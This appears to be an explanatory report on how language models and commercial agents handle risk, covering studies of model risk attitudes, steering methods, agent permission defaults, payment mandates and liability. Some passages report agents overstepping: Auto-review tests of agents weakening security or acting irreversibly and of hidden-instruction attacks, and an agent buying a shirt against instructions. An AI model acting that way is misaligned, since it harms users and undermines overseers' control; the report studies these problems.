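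Sun and colleagues, who separate the perception of danger from the willingness to accept it, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model completed 100 trials of three tasks, and 100 people did the same tasks:

- **Drone navigation.** The model steers a drone across a grid while a hidden wind pushes it off course, then rates the danger from 0 to 100. The measure of risk-taking compares how often it pressed forward in the wind with how often it corrected its course.
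- **Triage.** The model follows a simulated patient's vital signs, rates the danger to the patient and assigns one of five levels of urgency. Underrating a serious case costs more than overrating a minor one.
- **Investing.** The model sees the recent prices of three assets, rates the market's risk and divides its money among them. A larger share in the most volatile asset counts as more risk-taking.

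The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). For each model and task, they estimated how the category Y depended on the model's own danger rating x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

ln[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

The θₖ locate the boundaries between categories, and β measures how strongly the decision responds to perceived danger. The fitted equation gives an expected category for every danger rating, and the average of these expected categories over all ratings is the model's risk attitude, a number between 1 and 5. A model that overestimates danger but responds typically to its own estimate therefore gets a typical score. This assumes that every model uses the rating scale the same way. If one model rates a danger 70 and another rates it 50, but both act the same way, the first will look bolder.

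Most models were consistent when tests were repeated. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar danger ratings, it made the same category of decision 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time, and only 66% of the time in triage. The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

| Rank | Drone | Triage | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | Grok 4 |
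| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

Without Grok 4, the models' order is identical in all three tasks, which would happen by chance once in 14,400 times. But the researchers set Grok 4 aside after seeing that it was the exception. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 for the other five models and about 0.62 for all six. By the approximation the paper uses, chance alone would produce a value of at least 0.62 about 10% of the time. The agreement between triage and investing is better supported because it holds for all six models.

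With a stable ranking, an operator could expect GPT-5.2 to be bolder than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a new task, but could not say how bold. The ranking of models by β, the strength of their response to danger, was not stable. The investing task also departs from the usual meaning of risk tolerance, because the paper lists the same expected log-return for all three assets, so the volatile asset had more variable returns but a barely higher average.

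Sun and colleagues report that the models occupy a narrow band near the middle of the human range. Part of this is surely due to the small number of models. If scores follow a bell curve, six randomly chosen people would on average cover only half the range of a hundred. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, which probably made individual estimates noisier and therefore more spread out. If the models' range really is narrow, very cautious and very bold users will find no model whose default suits them. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback averages people's attitudes, though they did not compare models before and after such training.

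Poker provides some further evidence of stable differences between models. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When each model played against copies of itself, all six won a similar share of hands, but their playing styles differed. When different models played each other, those styles produced unequal returns. Gemini won 8.1% of hands in these games, down from 16.7% against copies of itself, but its average winnings per hand won rose from 28 chips to 163.

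### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, looked for the source of such differences in the training that makes models safe to use. They gave 50 models, which they accessed in January 2025, five tests, each 100 times. The tests asked a model to:

- describe its own attitude to risk
- rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10
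- bet any part of $10
- choose among six gambles
- divide money between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond

Some models bet everything and others bet nothing. Models with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. On two of the tests, the safety ranking explained only 8% to 9% of the variation in the risk ranking.

The researchers then changed the training themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on 178 examples that contrast a harmless, helpful or honest answer with a bad one. Mistral began with the least safety training and changed most. Its accuracy on questions about harmlessness rose from 56% to 100%, and its appetite for risk fell on every test:

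| Test of Mistral 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Average bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Choice of gamble (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Allocation to the stock fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

In the choice of gambles, Mistral's choice moved from roughly the fourth option, an even chance of 16 or 52, to the second, an even chance of 24 or 36. This lowered the average payoff by 4 units and narrowed the gap between the two outcomes from 36 to 12. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score reduced risk appetite by 2% to 8%, depending on the test. The largest effect was on the bet, which fell by about 81 cents out of $10.

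The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The estimate is based on a sample of five models, and collecting 500 answers from each doesn't make that sample larger. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on ethics, barely changed. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also dropped from 70% to 17%, so the tuning may have affected more than its ethics.

A small bet could reflect how a model read the prompt rather than its risk tolerance, because the wording is ambiguous. The prompt gives a 33% chance "to win two and a half times the amount you bet". If the stake is returned on top of the winnings, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model bets all $10. If it isn't, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and the same model bets nothing.

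Ouyang and colleagues also had the models forecast companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls, on a scale from −1 to 1. Mistral's average forecast fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full tuning, which they interpret as excessive caution. But "no change" and "no information" both scored 0, so the drop may instead reflect more "no information" answers.

They expected more thoroughly aligned versions of ChatGPT to be more cautious, but the GPT models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested moved from caution toward neutrality. OpenAI changed much else between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6, so this doesn't refute the tuning experiment. But it suggests that other parts of training can outweigh the effect of alignment on caution, and that a developer can't infer a model's risk tolerance from how much safety training it has had.

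### Ways of changing the level

A prompt is the easiest way to change a model's risk level, and the only one available to most users and deploying businesses. The effect can be large. In Wang and colleagues' test, cautious and aggressive prompts shifted the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 15.9 to 44.6. But a prompt like "be cautious" doesn't specify how cautious to be, so the degree still depends on the model.

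Better wording gives somewhat more control over an agent's risk-taking. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared prompts for agents in a simulated foraging task with predators. One set described a general personality. Another combined an attitude with an intention, such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option." The second set produced a wider range of risk-taking than the first, which also changed how the agents learned.

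Training can weaken a prompt's effect. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned Mistral for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty together, it bet nothing even when told to be risk-loving. A version tuned only for harmlessness still followed instructions, betting $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it. A company that offers users a choice of risk levels should therefore check after every update that the model still responds to each one.

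Wang and colleagues generated example choices from a target utility curve and put up to 40 of them in the prompt. The models did not get better at matching the target on new lotteries, however many examples the prompt included.

Further training worked much better. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the target's choices, with direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour the target's choice over the alternative. One target was the logarithmic curve from the flight example. The six models matched its choices on 78% to 86% of new lotteries after supervised fine-tuning and 85% to 92% after preference optimization. Always following the curve would have matched only 94% of them, because the target choices included some randomness.

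Those percentages overstate the precision because they include lotteries where a wide range of curves lead to the same choice. The training, which used lotteries about money, also carried over unevenly to a questionnaire about everyday risks. It changed the answers about finance far more than those about health, recreation or ethics. The model trained to seek risk also rated risky activities as less dangerous. Sun and colleagues describe this as a change in the model's perception of danger as well as its tolerance. A user who wanted a bolder agent would not have asked for the change in perception.

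A fourth method changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, applied it to Gemma 2 9B in three steps:

1. They had the model choose 3,000 times between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. Each time they kept the winner and replaced the loser with a new random gamble, so the gambles that survived showed what the model preferred.
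2. They recorded the model's internal activity as it evaluated each gamble, and used regression to find a pattern that tracked those preferences.
3. They added or subtracted the pattern, at various strengths, while the model made new choices.

Adding the pattern made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A pattern based on certainty equivalents also worked, but one based on words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. Matching a strength setting to a particular user's risk tolerance requires measuring the choices the model makes at that setting. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

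A model's default risk tolerance may not carry over between tasks either. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four small open models in two games, one where the player turns over cards for rewards and risks a penalty, and another where the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. Steering a model with patterns taken from its own choices in one game strongly changed its play in that game, but had only 7% of that effect in the other. Zhu and colleagues found broader effects, but in their tests on less similar tasks, models rated risky activities and completed sentences about them rather than taking actions.

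### Whether the tests predict what an agent does

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a lottery question may not predict well how an agent will behave in a real task. A small change to a lottery can also reverse the conclusion about the model's risk tolerance.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, showed this with the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the average prize (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …), so the average is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

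The researchers asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the most they would pay. In the runs that allowed some randomness in the answers, the median bid was $10. That looks like ordinary human caution, and it is also close to the roughly $10.95 that the logarithmic traveller with $1,000 would pay.

They then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the average prize $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that average. The shorter game never pays more than the original, so nobody has a reason to bid more for it, and the logarithmic traveller's limit would stay at about $10.95. Yet at least 12 models must have raised their bids, because half of the 28 had offered $10 or less for the original game.

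The original bids therefore did not come from a stable aversion to risk. The models may calculate the average when it is finite and otherwise give a number that sounds reasonable. Huang and colleagues treat bidding the average as a departure from human reasoning, but it is not necessarily a fault in an agent, since some users are risk-neutral. The problem is that the same model looks cautious in one version of the game and risk-neutral in the other.

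Other variations were more worrying. When the prompt said that the player had $100 or $10,000, only 5 of the 28 models raised their bids moderately with wealth, and 13 were classed as bidding nearly everything. Such a model would ignore its user's risk capacity. Adding "Imagine you are a human" left 73 of 112 response patterns in the same category as before. In three pairs of Qwen models, training to follow instructions lowered 25 of 48 bids but made only 10 of 42 response patterns more human-like. That fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding that tuning makes models bet less, but it suggests that smaller bets don't necessarily reflect a steadier attitude. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and asked for only a number, so an agent that plans at length might do better.

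Models' self-reports are even weaker evidence. Kocielnik and colleagues also built steering patterns from descriptions of risk-taking people and from broad personality profiles. These changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and their play in none of 40. By combining patterns, the researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risk. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise reports a weak or absent link between models' self-reported self-control and their risk-taking. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, the link between models' personality scores and their play in the card game matched the human pattern little better than chance. Beyond risk, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports poorly predicted behaviour in scenarios written to match them,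 across 25 models and four personality traits.

Some evidence points the other way. Among Ouyang and colleagues' 50 models, those that called themselves risk-loving or risk-averse tended to choose accordingly, although in most tests only one of the two labels clearly predicted their choices. Sun and colleagues' ranking held across three very different tasks for five models. Both results compare models with one another, which can help a company choose between a bolder model and a more cautious one but doesn't establish how much risk either will take in its product. To learn that, a company with a travel agent would do better to give the agent several hundred decisions like the $400 fare, with varied prices, odds and budgets, and record when it buys.

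## What agent products set by default

Companies that sell agents add their own controls around the model. In the main agent products of late 2026, these are mostly permission settings.

### Personal agents

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026. Each Dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat. It asks for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026).

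OpenAI gives more detail about the apps that people connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists four levels:

- "Always ask" means that ChatGPT asks before it reads anything in the app or changes anything there.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely, but it asks before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it take low-risk actions alone. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
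- "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. The standard account-wide menu leaves this level out, though some individual apps offer it.

The third level applies unless another policy overrides it, so ChatGPT can take some actions on its own even if the customer never opens the settings. OpenAI decides which actions these are, and may give extra review to those that can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

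These criteria are based on the type of action, regardless of the amount spent or the odds of a bad result. A $20 book and a $2,000 holiday are both purchases. Waiting for a cheaper fare would not trigger a prompt, because it isn't an action in any app.

Users can change the level for all their apps or for one connected account. They can also loosen it from an approval prompt, where one button approves the current action and every later low-risk action on the same account. Someone who chose "Always ask" could undo that choice for their email account while trying to send a single message. Employers have more power than users. In a managed workspace, administrators can switch an app off, and a user's saved approval never overrides the workspace's restrictions.

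Meta's competing agent, Muse, came out on 8 September 2026. Users can name it, give it an avatar and customize how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The trade site PPC Land reports that Muse asks before it sends an email or spends money. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying that users set how much access each connected app gets, and that a second agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel might stop Muse from leaking a user's data.

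Office agents have similar defaults. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* explains that the company's agent, Work, asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI lets businesses build their own agents, and its *Workspace agents security overview* gives human approval as the default for any action that can change data. The person who builds the agent can change that default, so an employee who uses a colleague's agent may work with a looser setting that she didn't choose.

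### Shopping and payments

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot pay without seeing the user's card details. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet was at first available only to US Pro subscribers. OpenAI extended it to US Plus subscribers on 2 December and kept the approval step, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

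Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. At more than a million businesses, Muse can use a payment method the customer has saved in Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase only. This strictly limits spending and protects well against a shop that tries to charge twice. The card network Mastercard has also tested purchases by agents. Information Age reports that an agent bought cinema tickets in Australia with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, with the cardholder's consent.

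Shoppers seem to want this much control. AdNews' *Australian shoppers want agentic AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 Australians who had recently bought something online. 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping agent, but only 4% wanted AI help at the checkout. The low figure is more believable because the survey's sponsors, PayPal and the software company Commerce, would gain from more enthusiasm about AI checkouts.

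The approval step may not last, though. Steele reports that OpenAI wants agents to eventually have more control over purchases. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. If the user approves an instruction in advance and the agent then buys without asking again, the instruction's wording matters far more than it does now.

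### Coding agents, and how users loosen their settings

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In its default mode, it can read files, edit those in one chosen folder and run commands inside the sandbox, but it must ask before it uses the internet or goes beyond the folder. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends this mode for most tasks. Desktop app users must turn on the looser modes in the settings before they can select them.

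The best figures on what people do with such defaults come from OpenAI staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe three ways users deal with constant approval requests. Some switch to full access, where the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write rules that are too broad. For example, a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run any command that begins with "python", which is close to full access because a Python program can do almost anything. And some users approve commands without fully understanding them.

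OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When Codex requests to act outside the sandbox, a second agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then decides whether to allow it. Auto-review soon accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's use within OpenAI. OpenAI's employees know the product unusually well, so its customers may use it differently.

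An illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions shows why staff liked it:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The default mode would have interrupted the user with 720 requests. Answering them at ten seconds each would take two hours, and a person who expects nearly all of them to be harmless will probably stop reading them carefully.

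But the snapshot is weak evidence that Auto-review catches dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 acceptable requests, and the snapshot has seven denials. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tested safety separately, on artificial cases. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It stopped 99.3% of attacks through hidden instructions, or 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Researchers often agreed that the cases it let through were not serious enough to block.

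In the default mode, the user decides whether a command is too dangerous. With Auto-review, a model that OpenAI trained and instructed makes that decision instead, using a threshold that OpenAI chose.

Some developers use the word "risk" for these settings. ZeroClaw Labs' *Autonomy Levels*, part of the manual for an agent that users configure themselves, tells them to assign each agent a "risk profile". The profile's level can be "readonly", "supervised" (the default) or "full". This level determines only how freely the agent may act, whereas a financial adviser's risk profile describes how much a client is willing to lose.

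### Agents that handle investments

OpenAI has been more careful with its users' savings. A spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company trained an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, and its page *ChatGPT agent* now directs people to others. In May 2026 OpenAI began to preview a feature that connects to US customers' financial accounts and helps them budget and plan, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT wants to be hooked up to your savings account* (2026). OpenAI's index of help pages, *ChatGPT*, describes the feature as a way to review spending, balances and subscriptions.

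OpenAI's permission rules for connected apps list financial transactions among the actions that may need extra review. An order placed through a connected brokerage app would therefore probably trigger a prompt. But approving orders one at a time is a poor way to control the risk of a portfolio. Suppose an agent proposes 20 shares, each for 5% of the user's savings, and each share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 40%. If the returns are independent, the portfolio's standard deviation is 40% / √20, or about 9%. If the agent has picked 20 chip makers and the correlation between any two is 0.7, it is

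40% × √(0.7 + 0.3/20) ≈ 34%

The user would see the same number of prompts for the same amounts in both cases.

Unlike the products above, regulated investment services start by asking how much risk the client will accept, because suitability rules require them to find out. The table compares one such service with those products.

| Product | What needs approval by default | Limit on money or damage | Who sets or changes it |
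|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (OpenAI, September 2026) | Sensitive actions | Payment through Wallet only after approval | OpenAI requires approval; the user gives it |
| Apps connected to ChatGPT | Often purchases, messages, deletions and other higher-risk actions | ChatGPT may refuse an action | OpenAI classifies actions; user picks a level; employer can restrict it |
| Muse (Meta, September 2026) | Sending email, spending money | Single-use card for the approved purchase at shops without Link | Meta requires approval; user sets each app's access |
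| ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI, November 2026) | Every purchase | The total the user has approved | OpenAI requires the check |
| Work (Mistral AI) | Any change in an outside system | The user can stop each change | User approves; the organization has its own controls |
| OpenAI workspace agents | Any action that can change data | Workspace policies | The agent's author, within the employer's policies |
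| Codex (OpenAI) | Internet use, leaving the chosen folder | The sandbox | User can switch on looser modes |
| Finances in ChatGPT (preview, May 2026) | User connects the accounts | Use is to review accounts and plan | User |
| Robo-adviser under EU rules | Depends on the service | Advice must fit the client's tolerance and ability to bear losses | Regulator requires the questions; client answers |

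Only the robo-adviser has to ask about risk tolerance. With the other products, the user decides what the agent may access and whether to approve a particular action it proposes.

### How a payment mandate records an instruction

An agent that buys without asking each time needs some proof that its user wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for payments by agents, uses mandates for this. A mandate is a signed record of what the user asked for and approved, and so works like a goal template that other companies can check. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes what a chain of such records would need if a shop and a payment service were to rely on it. For a plane ticket, it would work like this:

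1. The user types "Get me a return flight to Washington for at most $700, and book it by Friday."
2. The company that provides the agent keeps the original words and converts them into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as one return ticket, a maximum of $700 and a Friday deadline.
3. The user looks at this structured version and approves it, or corrects it if the conversion is wrong.
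4. The provider puts the user's account, the agent and the task into one record and signs it digitally. The signature is a number computed from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed, and the check fails if somebody has changed $700 to $900.
5. Before each action, the systems involved check it against the limits. The airline and the payment service link their own records to the mandate, so that an investigator can later follow the purchase from the request to the charge.

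Payment systems have begun to assemble these pieces. Wagman points out that a signature proves what the user authorized but can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. In practice, Wagman writes, the permissions still centre on price limits, timing and product details. Each of these limits some risk and leaves other choices to the agent:

| Field | What it rules out | What it leaves to the agent |
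|---|---|---|
| Price, at most $700 | A dearer ticket | Whether to buy at $400 or wait |
| Timing, by Friday | A later purchase | How many days to gamble on the fare |
| Product, return ticket on set dates | The wrong route or dates | Refunds, bags and layovers, unless the user named them |

Wagman imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that drops checked baggage. All of this stays within the budget. A date field would have prevented the wrong weekend, but the family would have had to anticipate the other problems.

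Refundability can matter more than the user's risk tolerance. Suppose the airline also sells a fully refundable ticket for $460. The agent can buy it today and, if the fare drops to $300 tomorrow, cancel it and buy the cheaper ticket. With a 70% chance of paying $300 and a 30% chance of keeping the $460 ticket, the average cost is $348 and the worst case is $460. Waiting without a ticket costs $390 on average and $600 at worst. The risk-neutral traveller and the logarithmic traveller with $1,000 disagreed about the $400 ticket, but both prefer the refundable one. Both would still prefer it at any price up to about $580, as long as the refund is complete and the cheaper seat is available. A mandate for the "lowest price" would steer the agent away from the refundable ticket, because $460 is more than $400.

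A price limit can even encourage an agent to gamble. If the limit is $500 and the agent waits, there is a 30% chance that the fare rises to $600 and the agent can't buy a ticket. If the developer scores the agent on the average price of the tickets it buys, that outcome doesn't count, so the agent would treat waiting as a way to get a $300 ticket. The user would still have a 30% chance of missing the trip. A lower limit protects the user's money but not the plans that depend on the purchase.

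A mandate could deal with the wait directly by turning the traveller's certainty equivalent into an order, such as "buy as soon as the fare is $408 or less" for the logarithmic traveller. Another company can easily check this rule because it doesn't depend on the agent's forecast, but that also means the rule doesn't adjust when the forecast changes. If the chance of a price drop rises to 75%, the logarithmic traveller's figure falls to $391, and an agent following the old rule would buy too early. Checking the rule would also require a record of the fares the agent saw and passed over, which a record of payments doesn't contain.

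Wagman proposes that mandates include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and when the agent should check with them, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That would help most with risks that people can name beforehand. A user who has never thought about fare changes won't write a condition about them, so the product would need to prompt the user about them.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

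For now, the user usually bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) compares using an agent to lending someone your credit card. The bank treats the payment as authorized by the customer, even if the agent picked the wrong item. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's mistaken purchases. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a card's existing protections. But according to Wagman, existing dispute procedures don't clearly establish who should bear the loss when a shop delivers exactly what an agent ordered but the agent chose badly.

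Disobedient agents cause a different problem. In Fortune's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the instruction. One possible cause is that the user gave the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop still accepts that access and doesn't receive the new instruction, which only the agent's provider has.

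The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would address part of this. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026. It would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, and it would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the records of different companies. The record-keeping requirement covers actions taken, so an agent that did not buy a $400 fare might have nothing to record.

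Wagman suggests that lawmakers decide in advance who bears a loss, for instance by placing it on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Card payments offer a precedent. The party that had not adopted chip technology became liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade. For many purchases by agents, this test would place the loss on the provider, because it can add one question about refunds to its product, while each customer would have to foresee the problem alone. But the test is harder to apply to a gamble that went badly. An agent that waits and then pays $600 has stayed within a $700 mandate, and the airline has delivered the right ticket. The user could complain only that the agent took more risk than they wanted, and that would be hard to prove if nobody had asked them how much risk they would accept.

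Existing consumer law covers retailers more clearly than it covers the user's own agent. The lawyer Black notes that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a report on agents and consumers on 9 March 2026, along with separate guidance for businesses. According to the consumer group Which?, retailers must give people the information they need for an informed purchase, and the CMA has confirmed that this also applies to the AI agents retailers use. A British family in Wagman's example might therefore have a complaint against an airline whose agent hid the loss of the checked bags, but these rules would not help with the distant hotel their own agent picked.

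Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, has examined agents in a wider study of AI. One of its concerns is that large technology companies are building AI into services people already use, which may make customers less able or willing to switch. If so, users would be less likely to control risk by choosing among competing agents. A person whose email, calendar and payment cards are all connected to one company's agent is unlikely to leave because a rival is slightly more cautious when buying air fares.

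KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that banks have begun to warn customers to be careful with AI purchases. Most of the practical advice is about limiting access. In Kiplinger, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, recommends giving an agent read-only access, checking the bank's terms on agents and setting up a separate account with a limited balance for the agent to spend. He also recommends turning on instant alerts for that account and, if something goes wrong, contacting the bank quickly, disputing the charge in writing and revoking the agent's access. The separate account is probably the most useful of these steps for an agent that shops, because it caps the loss whatever the agent does. It lets the user set risk capacity by hand. Read-only access is safer still, but it prevents the agent from buying anything.

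### Risk within the permitted actions

A permission page doesn't describe how an agent chooses among permitted actions. Suppose Codex can repair a program in two ways without leaving its folder. A quick edit takes 10 minutes but has a 10% chance of breaking something that takes another two hours to fix. A careful rewrite takes 25 minutes and always works. The quick edit takes 22 minutes on average, so an agent that wants to save time will choose it. A user with a meeting in an hour would want the careful rewrite. Codex could make either choice without asking, and even a user who had selected full access wouldn't know which to expect.

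The same permissions can also produce different behaviour after a change of model. Dots launched with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI replaces it with a bolder model, a Dot may wait longer for cheaper fares under the same approval rules. This is plausible because Mikaelson and colleagues measured a shift between generations of OpenAI's models. A user who read the permission settings closely at sign-up would have no way to notice such a change.

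## Experiments on how instructions change the risk an agent takes

Users can try to change a model's default risk tolerance with an instruction. Since 2025, several research groups have collected the instructions people write for AI agents and advisers, or varied the form of those instructions. Only the study of financial advice measures risk directly, as the share of savings in stocks. The other studies involve risk only through bargaining, or not at all.

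### Prompts for financial advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 US adults to write to an AI adviser, and 952 gave usable answers. Each person wrote three prompts: a description of their finances, a request for advice on spending, and a request for advice on dividing savings between stocks and safer options. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the requests 27. Only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

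The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow GPT-5.2's advice all their lives. They repeated five steps for every year from age 22 to 89:

1. They drew a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status.
2. They replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own and left the rest of the wording alone.
3. GPT-5.2 answered in at most 200 words.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four types of investment.
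5. Random draws set the person's pay, employment and investment returns, and the next year began with the new balances.

The prompt for each simulated person therefore uses a different respondent's words each year. The results show how groups of prompts differ on average, but not what would happen to one person who wrote timid prompts for 40 years.

GPT-5.2's advice put about 65% of savings in stocks on average, and over 99% of the simulated people held some. In reality, a third of the respondents held none, and the others had about 40% of their wealth in stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues count the change as an improvement because it brings people closer to life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest as they age. But a respondent who avoids stocks because they dislike risk would end up with more risk than they chose. By a keyword count, 40% of the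 investment requests mentioned a risk preference, and the rest left the level of risk to the model.

One respondent, a 23-year-old earning $30,000, asked for "preferably slow gain" and a "somewhat safe" way to invest. GPT-5.2 recommended building an emergency fund, first of $1,000 and later of three to six months' essential expenses. It then recommended an index fund or a target date fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as a stated retirement year approaches. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $6,633 of savings for the year, with $5,633 of it, or 85%, in stocks. Part of the measured risk comes from this conversion, because the same advice could also justify buying no stocks that year, since an emergency fund of six months' expenses would have taken all the savings.

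### A fuller prompt with no risk level

The researchers summarized the advice by asking what kind of investor would choose it. They used a common utility function for spending c,

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where a higher γ means more caution. A γ of 0 is risk neutrality, and as γ approaches 1 the function behaves like the logarithm in the flight example. The advice fitted a γ of 5.2. For an investor like that, an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year is as good as a certain $58,200. For the logarithmic investor it is as good as $70,700.

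They also replaced people's prompts with a detailed "academic" one. It listed the person's age, income, balances and work history, stated what returns to expect, and told the model to act as a professional adviser, but it didn't specify a risk tolerance. The new prompt made spending much steadier over a lifetime and when people lost their jobs, but γ only fell to 4.7. At that value, the same gamble is worth about $59,100. A template can therefore collect a lot of information and barely change the model's risk level.

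These values of γ are rough summaries. The economic model matches the advice on people's own prompts only if the investor cares slightly more about next year's spending than this year's, which is unusual. It also fits poorly between ages 25 and 45, when GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks than the economic model could explain.

GPT-5.2 also let risk drift with the market. If a portfolio is 65% stocks and their price rises by 30% while the rest stays flat, stocks become about 71% of the portfolio. With either kind of prompt, the advice typically left them there, whereas an earlier study found that real investors reverse about half of such a change. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model was advising only on new savings, not existing ones. A user who wants constant risk would have to ask for rebalancing, a term many people don't know.

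### Separating the prompt from the label

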